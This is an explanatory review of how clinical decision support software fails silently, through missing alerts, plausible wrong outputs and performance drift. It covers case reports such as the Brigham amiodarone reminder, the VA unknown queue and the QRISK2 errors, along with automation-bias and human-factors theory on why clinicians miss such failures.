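# Human oversight of automated clinical decision support: detecting silent malfunctions and keeping clinicians' authority

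## Automated advice in clinical care and how it fails without warning

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician warnings, scores, recommendations or image readings about a particular patient. The first computer versions date from the 1970s. They were slow to use, poorly connected to other hospital systems and rarely found outside academic settings (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, 2020). Today the software runs inside electronic health records and ordering screens, and a hospital doctor may encounter it many times in one shift.

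Some clinical decision support software follows rules written by experts, such as "if the patient takes drug A and someone orders drug B, show a warning". The rest uses machine learning, in which a model estimates an answer from patterns in earlier patients' records or images. Sutton and colleagues thought in 2020 that machine-learning systems had yet to reach widespread use. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes health systems that increasingly deploy them, both to predict risk and to draft text. In most of these uses a clinician makes the final decision, and hospitals rely on that clinician to catch the software's mistakes before they reach the patient, but some faults are very hard to notice.

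### One patient, three systems

A hypothetical 76-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, is admitted to hospital with a urinary infection. The admitting doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. The ordering software compares the new order with her medication list and, in better systems, with her age, laboratory results and dose timing. If the two drugs match an entry in its table of harmful combinations, the software displays a warning. In the simulated prescribing system that Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues built for *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), the warning showed the general type of problem, then the details, and the prescriber could either remove the drug or keep it and give a reason. The doctor still has to decide whether the interaction matters for this woman.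 Another antibiotic might work as well, or it might be reasonable to keep this one and test her clotting more often.

A deterioration score uses a hospital patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and recent blood results to estimate her risk of becoming critically ill in the coming hours. If the estimate exceeds a threshold the hospital has chosen, a nurse or doctor receives an alert. The alert gives a risk but not a diagnosis, so someone has to go to the bedside, work out whether the cause is sepsis, a bleed or a badly attached sensor, and choose between tests, treatment, a transfer to intensive care and doing nothing.

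Before morning she falls and hits her head. Because of the warfarin, even a small bleed inside the skull is dangerous, so the doctor orders a CT scan. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool for this kind of scan as its worked example. The tool highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor must still read the images, make a diagnosis and quickly decide what to do.

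The drug alert is a backstop, since it appears after the doctor has made a choice. The deterioration score directs staff to a patient whom nobody may have been watching. The scan reading accompanies a judgement that the radiologist has to make anyway. If the score fails, there may therefore be no human assessment to fall back on, whereas if the scan tool fails, a radiologist is still looking at the relevant scan.

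### Faults that nobody sees

A silent malfunction is a fault that produces no error message or other obvious sign, so people continue to rely on the system. Obvious faults, such as a frozen ordering screen or a pregnancy warning on every order for a male patient, delay work and can hurt people, but someone phones the help desk within the hour and staff know they are working without the software. Silent malfunctions can take three forms.

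In the simplest failure, a warning or result that should appear does not. Suppose the pharmacy gives warfarin a new code in the drug catalogue, but the interaction rule still uses the old one, so the woman's antibiotic order goes through without a warning. On the screen, an unchecked order looks the same as one that has passed the check. Adam Wright and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced similar faults to software updates, mismatched data codes and rules that someone had switched off by mistake. Their cases include an alert for the heart drug amiodarone that stopped firing.

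A plausible wrong output is an incorrect answer that looks normal. Suppose the CT tool's developers trained it on images from a different make of scanner, and it returns a 3% probability of haemorrhage for the woman's scan, although a thin layer of blood lies along the inside of her skull. That 3% looks the same as the 3% the tool correctly gave the previous patient. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes how a usually reliable model can fail in this way: given an input unlike its training data, it may confidently predict a low risk where a safer design would have flagged the case as unfamiliar, and a busy clinician then stops considering alternatives.

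Performance drift is a gradual fall in accuracy because patients, practice or data have changed since developers built the system. It can happen even if nobody alters the model. Suppose the hospital begins to admit many transplant patients, whose medicines can mask a fever, and the deterioration score misses one or two more sick people each month than it did the year before. New devices, new coding systems and changes in how common a disease is can all cause drift, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026). Systems that keep learning after installation can also drift because the model itself changes.

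On any given day, drift appears as missing alerts and wrong scores, much as the other faults do. A pattern across hundreds of patients distinguishes it, but a single doctor sees only a handful of them. The pattern can mislead even someone who has all the records. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that if staff respond to a high score and prevent the crisis, the score will look less accurate afterwards, because the patients it marked as high-risk did not deteriorate. A fall in measured accuracy may therefore mean that the model is failing or that the treatment is working.

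### What clinicians do with the output

Researchers sort the resulting human mistakes into errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt, and errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice. A commission error can also be a failure to act. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, it consisted of *not* prescribing a safe drug after a false alert. The CT tool's 3% doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is advice but, like a missing prompt, it makes further checking look unnecessary. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* cites a similar case, a study in which specialists reading ambiguous mammograms took the absence of computer prompts as reassurance that the patient needed no further examination.

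Researchers attribute both kinds of error to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take the absence of an alert as reassurance, without enough checking. Lyell and colleagues use an older definition from human-factors research, in which the automated cue becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Doctors also overlook drug interactions when they have no software, so an error alone is not evidence of automation bias. A study has to compare people who have faulty support with people who have none before it can attribute errors to the bias.

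Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts after exposure to many that are irrelevant or false. *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's PSNet, cites a 2014 study of 66 intensive-care beds where the bedside monitors generated more than 2 million alerts in a month, or 187 per patient per day. According to the primer, most alerts have no clinical consequence and clinicians should usually ignore them. Harm occurs when clinicians, out of habit, also ignore an alert that matters. The same doctor can have both alert fatigue and its apparent opposite, automation bias, clicking past the warnings that appear and trusting that an order without a warning is safe.

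An override is a clinician's decision to proceed against an alert or recommendation. Overrides can be right or wrong, so the override rate (the share of displayed alerts that users do not accept or act on) cannot by itself show whether clinicians are careless or the alerts are poor. A hard stop is an alert that clinicians cannot override with a click. It blocks the action until the user meets a condition or someone else approves, such as a pharmacist who must release an antibiotic. A hard stop is harder to ignore than other alerts, which also makes it worse when the rule behind it is wrong.

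Professional discretion is a clinician's authority, and practical ability, to depart from a system's output on their own judgement. The practical ability is easy to underrate, because a clinician who is free to disagree can still face more work and a greater risk of liability for doing so. In *Clinician in the loop*, David Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the tool could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrules it, they have to justify skipping the biopsy in writing and reassure the patient, and they may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool proves right.

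### Who acts first

How much these failures matter depends on when a person gets involved. Poursoltan and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each output and decides whether to use it before anyone acts on it. All three systems in the woman's story work this way. With a human on the loop, the system starts an action while staff monitor and review it, and they may intervene. For example, the CT tool might move her scan to the front of the radiologist's queue before anyone has looked at it. In an automated arrangement, the system acts alone within set limits and passes certain cases to people. Poursoltan and colleagues mention a recent medical example, a Utah programme that allows AI models to refill prescriptions. Hospitals can also test a model without affecting care through a shadow run, in which the model processes live data but clinicians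 don't see its output.

People use these labels loosely. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls "human-in-the-loop" widely endorsed but poorly defined, and the EU's AI Act gives human oversight its own legal meaning.

Human-in-the-loop review is probably the strictest arrangement for wrong outputs, but it can't catch missing ones. If a warfarin alert fails to fire, the reviewer has nothing to approve or reject, so the review never begins. With human-on-the-loop oversight, staff also have to find the error while they can still undo it. With full automation, if the software selects the cases that people see, a fault in that selection can hide every other fault.

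### Why the power to overrule is not enough

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, and give preconditions for each. To monitor, the overseer must have access to the relevant information, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. A policy that "the clinician may always override" meets only the requirement for authority.

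In each of the woman's three malfunctions, oversight fails before the clinician's authority matters. When the warfarin alert goes missing, nothing on the screen shows that a check failed. The doctor could still catch the interaction from memory or by looking it up, but the alert was meant to do that job. With the CT tool, the evidence is in the image, but the low probability may lead the radiologist to look at it less carefully. With the drifting score, the evidence exists only in pooled records that ward staff never see. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A 2026 commentary summarised by Duke Health's *Comment* gives a similar list from the clinical side: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability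 to intervene.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds with the help of an AI system, and cut the system's accuracy in steps from 90% to zero. Participants made the final call every time. Afterwards, only six reported, unprompted, that the system had got worse. The laboratory task had no patient to examine, so participants lacked some clues that a real doctor would have. However, few real malfunctions are as drastic as a system that ends up wrong every time.

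Clinicians are expected to catch the system's errors while using it to avoid their own, which limits how much more checking can help. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call it a fragile assumption that doctors can care for patients and also reliably correct complex software. AHRQ, in a brief on AI in diagnosis, notes the irony that hospitals often adopt these tools to reduce mental effort, and that clinicians may review the output less carefully to get that benefit. A radiologist who reads every scan as if the tool did not exist is well protected against its mistakes but saves no time.

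Telling clinicians to trust the software less cannot resolve this, as figures from Lyell and colleagues show. They gave 120 senior medical students prescribing scenarios that each contained one dangerous order. The students missed it in 49% of scenarios without decision support and in 8% with correct alerts. When the software failed to warn them, they missed it in 78%, even though they had been instructed to check everything against a drug reference. On these figures, and leaving false alerts aside, the students would do better with the software than without it if it caught a little over four in ten of the dangerous orders. Relying on flawed software can therefore be sensible overall and still harm a patient when an alert is missing.

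Different kinds of evidence answer different questions. Case reports show that a fault can happen and how, but not how often. Theories suggest why people miss rare failures, but these explanations still need testing. Experiments can show that wrong advice causes wrong decisions, though they usually include far more errors than a working system would make. In one mammogram study reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Hospital records show how clinicians responded to alerts, but contain no entry for an alert that failed to appear. Field trials measure effects on real care, and tests of monitoring methods show whether a method would have found a known fault. Audits check how a hospital's systems and safeguards perform under examination, surveys collect what people report, and rules set out what should happen.

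## Case reports of malfunctions that went unnoticed

The best-documented silent malfunctions come from Brigham and Women's Hospital, a Boston teaching hospital that had written its own outpatient record system. For *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Adam Wright's team could therefore read the source code, question the programmers and count how often each alert had appeared each day for five years. Outside researchers rarely get that much access to a commercial product. The team reconstructed four faults, two that suppressed alerts and two that produced far too many.

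To measure a fault, the team estimated how many alerts a working rule would have produced. They fitted a linear trend to the daily counts from before and after the fault, adjusted for lower weekend numbers, and used the result to predict the counts during the fault. The difference between the predicted and actual counts is their estimate of missing or surplus alerts. It overstates the number of patients affected, because the same reminder can appear many times for one person.

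### A drug code changes

Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms and commonly makes the thyroid underactive. The Brigham wanted everyone on the drug to have a thyroid test once a year, so its software displayed a reminder if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no test result from the past twelve months. The rule behind the reminder identified the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 someone changed that code to 7099, but nobody updated the rule.

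For the first year after the code for amiodarone changed, the broken rule gave the same output as a correct one. Patients who were already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued. Patients who started it after the change had the new code, which the rule did not recognise, but even a working rule would have shown no reminder until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as patients with the old code came off the drug and patients with the new code took their place. A doctor would have seen the reminder for some amiodarone patients and not for others, which is also what happens when the rule works.

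The fault lasted until February 2013, when Wright was demonstrating the record system for a study comparing several vendors' products. He happened to choose the amiodarone reminder as his example, and it failed to appear for several test patients who had taken the drug for more than a year and had never had a thyroid test. Staff traced the problem to the code and corrected the rule the next day. In a little over three years, the rule had produced 23,519 reminders, 9,774 (about 29%) fewer than predicted. The team counted reminders, not thyroid tests, and some doctors presumably ordered the test without a reminder, so the number of patients who went untested is unknown.

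### Two stray conditions

After the demonstration, the team graphed each of the system's 201 active alerts and inspected the graphs by eye. They immediately noticed that reminders to test two-year-olds for lead had dropped abruptly in 2009, stopped, and then resumed in 2011. State law requires regular lead testing of children, and the equivalent reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued normally.

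The gap was harder to explain than to detect. Staff had to record each rule change by hand in a separate database, but it contained no entry for this rule since 2006. An automatic log that few people knew about showed edits around when the fault began, but a bug in the log made it impossible to reconstruct their order. The team finally had backup tapes restored from a month before and a month after the fault began, and compared the two versions of the rule. Someone had added conditions for smoking status and the child's sex but left both blank. The software treated a blank condition as false, so no child could qualify for the reminder.

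Wright's team suspects that the editor meant to change a different rule and opened this one by mistake. If so, the editor would have tested the rule they thought they had changed, and the test would have passed. A regression test, which checks that a change has not broken anything else, might have caught the error, but the hospital did not run one. The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 176,708 reminders. Far fewer children were involved, because the software generated the reminder again whenever another member of staff opened the chart. Someone eventually removed the two conditions, again without recording the change, and the reminder had been working for more than a year before the team learned of the failure.

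### Faults that users noticed

The two faults that produced extra alerts drew complaints almost at once. In one, programmers had tidied the reminder-processing code during a software upgrade. A command meant only to prevent clashes between variable names caused reminders to appear for the wrong patients, often several times. Reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol screening appeared in the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy. The system displayed 1,240,017 alerts during the fault, compared with the 380,835 the team would have expected. Staff fixed the fault within a few days.

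The other fault affected a reminder to prescribe an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, to patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. The rule relied on a separate service to identify antiplatelet drugs. After someone rebooted that service's server, a database problem made the service classify no drug as an antiplatelet. The reminder then appeared even for patients already taking aspirin. In 19 days it appeared 94,343 times, compared with an expected 24,751. Although users reported the problem early, the technical teams needed most of those 19 days to find the cause.

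This second fault was probably more dangerous. A suggestion to start aspirin looks reasonable for someone with heart disease, and a hurried doctor might add a second antiplatelet drug without checking the medication list, whereas no doctor would order a mammogram for a baby boy. Users caught the fault because the suggestion appeared so often, even though it was plausible for an individual patient.

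*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* is inconsistent about who found these two faults. According to the methods section, the researchers found them by studying alert counts, but according to the results, users found them. Both may be right, because the team also discovered that users often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of. The surplus alerts lasted days or weeks, while the missing ones lasted years. Four cases from one hospital cannot establish a general rule, but the same difference probably occurs elsewhere, because people complain about an alert that interrupts them and have no reason to complain about one they never see.

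### Sixty-eight malfunctions at 14 sites

For *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), Wright, Ai and colleagues collected cases from other American hospitals, most of which used commercial record systems. This wider sample matters because a hospital that writes its own software might be unusually prone to such faults. They gathered 82 cases and had enough detail to classify 68, from 14 sites that included eight academic medical centres and two community hospitals. The largest group came from 92 interviews at five organisations. Because people can only describe faults they know about, the researchers also searched alert counts from four organisations and the comments doctors at one site typed when overriding alerts.

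Most of the causes were mundane:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff built a sound design incorrectly | 14 | An alert for an inhaled steroid also appeared for the nasal spray |
| The design itself was wrong | 11 | A rule meant for every type of heparin, a blood thinner, covered only one |
| A new drug or code arrived and nobody updated the rule | 10 | A monitoring reminder left out a new brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine |
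| The record software had a bug | 10 | An import routine scrambled diagnosis codes |
| Something went wrong in the move from one computing environment to another | 7 | A half-tested rule went live with a finished batch |
| The form of the data changed | 6 | The system began to store weights in kilograms instead of pounds |
| An external service failed | 4 | A drug classification service answered "false" to every query |
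| The alert's text did not match its logic | 3 | The text cited the patient's problem list, but the rule also used diagnoses from past visits |
| Someone wrongly left a rule on or off | 2 | A flu vaccine reminder stayed off in two separate years because the person who enabled it was on leave |
| Two rules shared a component | 1 | A correction to one rule's list of heart diagnoses broke another rule |

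Of the 68 rules, 37 had been faulty since the day they went live. The other 31 had worked and then failed, usually because something outside the rule had changed. Wright and colleagues note that people often took a substantial time to detect and correct these later failures, but they do not tabulate how long each one lasted, so the Brigham cases remain better evidence on duration.

Users reported 37 of the malfunctions. Reviews of alert counts uncovered 17, override comments uncovered five, and testing uncovered five. Analysts found two more by checking how staff were using the drugs and test codes that rules depended on. In the carbamazepine case, for example, an analyst noticed a sudden dip in prescriptions for one brand and found that doctors had switched to a new brand that the rule didn't include. The last two were found by accident, one during a demonstration and one during work on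 a different error. These figures understate how many faults testing catches, because the study generally excluded faults that staff had caught before a rule went live.

In 33 cases the rule produced alerts it should not have, and in 18 it failed to produce alerts it should have. In another 14 the alert appeared for the right patients but had the wrong text or suggested the wrong action, and in three the rule slowed the record system down. These counts are not a reliable measure of how common false alerts are relative to missing ones, because users reported more than half the cases, and they are much more likely to report a false alert than a missing one.

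In one case, a hospital used an outside service to judge whether doctors' imaging orders were appropriate. A connection fault stopped the results from arriving for four days, and a rule that had been producing more than 1,000 alerts a day produced none. Nobody complained, but an automated monitor detected the drop. It is unclear from the case whether the doctors failed to notice that the alerts had stopped or noticed and were relieved.

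Wright and colleagues also considered sorting the malfunctions by their effect on patients but had too little information to do so. The collection therefore describes in some detail how alerts fail, but it gives almost no indication of how often patients were harmed.

### Eye drops, nasal sprays and a blocked dose

Some faults recur because hospitals build the same mistaken assumption into their rules. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions in software that identified drugs by ingredient and mishandled their route of administration.

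Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking. One organisation had an alert for smokers who were not receiving any such treatment, and its list of treatments included every product that contained varenicline. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, it was added to the list automatically, and smokers who used it no longer triggered the alert. Automatic updating caused this fault, but it would have prevented the failure of the amiodarone rule at the Brigham, whose list did not update when a code changed. Someone therefore has to check new entries whether or not the list updates automatically.

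Several organisations made a similar mistake with beta-blockers, which doctors give to many heart patients. Their rules counted timolol eye drops, a beta-blocker used for glaucoma, as heart treatment, so they failed to suggest a beta-blocker for cardiac patients who were taking only the drops. Another organisation had set its software to ignore duplicate drugs if the patient took them by different routes. This setting is sensible for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but it also suppressed the warning for patients who were on both an oral and an injected anticoagulant.

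Three of the nine faults were found because doctors left comments when they overrode an alert. One doctor, prompted to monitor blood levels of a transplant drug, typed "cyclosporine is eye drops!" All three faults involved alerts that appeared when they should not have, which makes sense because doctors cannot comment on an alert that never appears. The varenicline fault was found only because one of the researchers saw a Facebook advertisement for the nasal spray and checked his organisation's lists. An audit found another error in a tool that recruited patients for a trial of blood-pressure drugs. The tool had selected people who were using minoxidil for hair loss. The series does not report how long the faults lasted.

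Hard stops can fail in the same way. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, describes a study at Korea's largest acute hospital, which had installed software to block excessive doses of high-risk drugs. Orders above the maximum dose became less frequent, but nine still went through. The researchers re-examined the program, found an error and corrected it, after which they found no more such orders. They could detect the failure because they had counted the excessive orders that went through, whereas a count of blocked orders would have suggested that the software was working.

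### Orders that reached nobody

In October 2020, a medical centre in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to adopt a new record system made by Cerner, which Oracle later bought. The VA inspector general's report, *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), describes a fault in how the system delivered orders. Although the fault did not involve clinical advice, it was as hard for doctors to notice as a missing alert, because a failed order looked exactly like a successful one.

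At a VA hospital, a doctor who ordered an X-ray or a follow-up appointment had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The list included locations that the software could not match to that type of order. If the doctor chose one of these, the system accepted the signature, gave no warning and sent the order to a holding list called the unknown queue. The department meant to carry out the order never received it. Hospital staff didn't know that the queue existed and could not open it.

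Patients noticed the problem first, when some asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician opened a support ticket, and the next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. By June 2021 the total was over 11,000, of which 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services. The discovery was quick compared with the Brigham cases, but the repair was slow. Until March 2022 the VA could not produce its own list of stranded orders and depended on a daily report from a Cerner employee, which hospital staff used to cancel and re-enter each order by hand. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. In June 2022 a VA executive told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but they checked it that morning and found 522.

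Unlike the alert studies, this case includes a count of harm. VA clinicians carried out 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events, of which two were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. The VA defines a minor event as one that causes no injury and requires no extra care. One of the major events involved a homeless man at risk of suicide, whose order for psychiatric follow-up went into the queue. Nobody scheduled the appointment, and he later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand and was admitted to hospital.

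The VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report. He attributed most unfulfilled orders to human error, such as data entry mistakes, and argued that the radiology orders should not have been included in the total. He had some support on the second point, because radiology staff with a particular level of access could find their unprocessed orders in another part of the system. VA OIG replied that staff still had to deal with every one of them. The inspectors have the stronger case on human error, because the software offered doctors invalid choices and then indicated that the order had succeeded, whereas the VA's old system warned the doctor and rejected invalid orders. But the inspectors did not independently verify the VA's data, so the harm figures are the VA's own.

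The same record system later had a different routing fault. According to EHRIntelligence's *OIG*, a trade-press account of three further inspections, the inspector general found that a system error in Columbus, Ohio, contributed to a patient's accidental overdose in 2022. The patient died about seven weeks after a missed appointment.

### A wrong score in English general practice

The QRISK2 calculator that TPP built into SystmOne, its record system for general practices, gave some wrong scores for years. QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and English GPs use it to help decide who should consider statins, which lower cholesterol. National guidance set the threshold for treatment at a risk of 20% until 2014 and 10% after that.

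According to TPP's explanation in Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets of clinical codes, and the company made mistakes when it matched them. The tool had also lacked some codes before its integration. The errors took effect when the calculator filled in its form from the patient's record. A GP who cleared the form and typed in the details got the right answer, according to an NHS England letter reproduced in Pulse's *In full*. Few GPs would have had a reason to do this, since pre-filling was meant to save them the typing.

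The cardiovascular risk calculator in TPP's IT system may have produced wrong scores from 2009 onwards. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) states that TPP identified the error in April 2016 and that it was repaired that June, but does not explain how TPP found it. Between those dates, the regulator had the tool disabled. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that the regulator also planned to investigate whether the calculator had stayed in use for too long after the problems emerged. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or roughly 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

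Practices across the country received wrong scores that looked plausible, because a GP cannot sense that a patient's ten-year risk is 12% and not 9%. The errors were mostly small and could raise or lower the score. The UK's device regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to patients low. But a small error matters when it moves someone across the treatment threshold, so NHS England asked practices to start with patients who were not on statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

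Even with a list of names, practices could not easily work out who had been harmed. The recalculated scores used current data, so part of any increase was due to the patient having aged. For patients on statins whose scores had fallen below 10%, nobody could tell what the score would have been without the drug, because it had lowered their cholesterol. Grant Ingrams, a GP representative, said in Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016) that GPs would also have to decide whether they would have chosen a different treatment at the time. TPP contributed £6.50 per affected patient towards the review, and practices had until the end of October 2017 to start any treatment that patients needed. The published reviews do not count any heart attacks or strokes the errors may have caused, or any patients who may have taken unnecessary statins because of them.

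### TruDi and the limits of device reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was. Two patients had strokes after an artery injury and have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

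If the allegations are true, this would be a wrong but plausible output with immediate consequences, because a surgeon who sees a normal-looking display has no reason to stop. The allegations are unproven. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits, and Reuters could not verify them.

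The increase from eight reports to at least 100 is weak evidence that the risk per operation rose, because the second period is longer than the first and the number of operations in each is unknown. Reporting habits may also have changed. The alleged injuries also don't fully match what the AI is said to do. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points chosen by the surgeon, whereas most of the reported injuries concern the location of instruments. A tracking fault could be unrelated to the new algorithm, or it could result from the way the algorithm and the older software work together. The FDA reports cannot settle the question because they are not meant to determine causes.

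Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 such reports on devices with AI or machine-learning functions, filed between 2010 and 2023. Every report lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date. Two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. Those high counts may reflect more conscientious reporting by the makers rather than worse products. The database recorded two deaths, but the text of both reports indicated that the device was not to blame.

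The reporting form is poorly suited to silent malfunctions. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred, a standard that regulators developed for hardware such as stents and hip implants. Babic and colleagues point out that the form has no suitable category for performance drift, or for a model that works well overall but badly for a particular group. Drift could therefore harm many people without being reported.

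More recent findings suggest that the database is incomplete for medical devices in general. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study published in the BMJ in November 2026. In 2019 the FDA announced that it was ending a programme that let manufacturers submit incidents in bulk, but it continued to allow summary reports through exemptions it never made public. In 57% of the summary reports the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly described several events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The study was not specific to AI, but these gaps also affect any assessment of an AI device that relies on the FDA's counts.

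### Only discovered faults get reported

All these cases became public because somebody found the fault, often by luck. If Wright had picked another drug for his demonstration, the amiodarone rule might have stayed broken for years longer. Faults that produce no complaints are the most likely to stay undiscovered, so the published cases probably overrepresent false alerts and underrepresent missing ones. The cases also come mainly from rule-based software, and none of the ten causes in the 68-case collection is performance drift.

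Even malfunctions that are noticed rarely get published. The Brigham team's literature search found only two earlier reports of similar malfunctions, both more than 20 years old, although 27 of the 29 chief medical information officers who answered the team's survey had experienced at least one.

Calculating a failure rate would require the number of faults, including undiscovered ones, and the number of rules in use over a known period. The review of 201 alerts at the Brigham comes closest to providing these numbers because the team looked at every active alert in one system. But they looked for unusual patterns on a graph, and a rule that had been wrong since its first day could have produced a steady line. The faults they describe are therefore a minimum, even for that hospital.

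## Theory: why people miss the rare failures of reliable systems

Doctors at the Brigham soon complained about unnecessary reminders, but for more than three years nobody noticed that the amiodarone reminder was skipping patients. Psychologists studying industrial plants and cockpits had explained such lapses decades earlier, without assuming that anyone was careless. A person supervising a reliable machine has little reason to check it, and gradually gets worse at checking for lack of practice.

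### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by. Designers who thought people unreliable had automated everything they could, which usually left the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurred. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An operator who has spent months watching a computer run the plant may handle the controls like a beginner, and has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they often use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Even an expert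 needs time to learn what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran a plant manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to intervene without warning can't prepare this way.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working, and operators don't watch a system closely if it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even a fully attentive operator would face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because the company installed the computer to make certain decisions better than a person can, and then asked a person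 to judge whether those decisions were right.

If the argument carries over to hospitals, a doctor whose software has checked every prescription for ten years will remember fewer drug interactions than one who had to look them up, and a doctor who trained with the software may never have learned them. When a warning fails to appear, even a conscientious doctor will probably not notice. If a deterioration score stops working, nurses who used it to decide whom to visit will know least about the patients it had not flagged. The problem should be worst with the most reliable software, because staff get the least practice at handling its failures. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

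The analogy with an industrial plant is imperfect because most clinical decision support advises rather than controls. Doctors still write prescriptions and radiologists still read scans, so the skill at risk is narrower, such as remembering an interaction or searching an image that the tool has marked as clear. The vigilance experiments also fit a nurse watching a bank of monitors better than a doctor who uses an ordering screen for two minutes at a time. Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies of industry and aviation, so only clinical data can show whether doctors lose skill in this way.

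Bainbridge's main design advice was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An automatic controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. By the same reasoning, a CT tool should reject a scan from an unfamiliar machine instead of returning a normal-looking 3%. Bainbridge also suggested "alarms on alarms" where a rare event needs a quick response. Gaube and colleagues would have radiologists correct the output for individual patients, and safety officers or developers look for faults across many patients.

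### Complacency and the cost of checking

The loss of skill Bainbridge described takes months or years, but people can also stop checking automation within a single session. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on this in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which roughly means not monitoring automation enough when it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency occurs when someone has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

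Clinicians, even senior ones, are likely to check software less as it becomes more reliable and the ward gets busier. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. Ordinary work does little to correct the habit of skipping checks, because there is usually no error to find, and when there is one, the harm may appear days later on another ward.

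Loss of skill and loss of attention call for different remedies. A doctor who has forgotten drug interactions needs practice, but one who knows them and didn't check needs more time or fewer competing tasks. The students tested by Lyell and colleagues did worse when the software failed to show an alert than when they had no software at all. They are unlikely to have lost their skills during one experiment, so inattention is the likelier cause.

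Some researchers object to the word "complacency". Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that the word implies the operator is at fault, and that researchers have not agreed on what complacency is or how to measure it. If the only evidence of complacency is that someone missed a failure, using complacency to explain the miss is circular. An experiment needs a separate measure of checking, such as whether the doctor opened the drug reference, and some standard for how much checking would have been reasonable.

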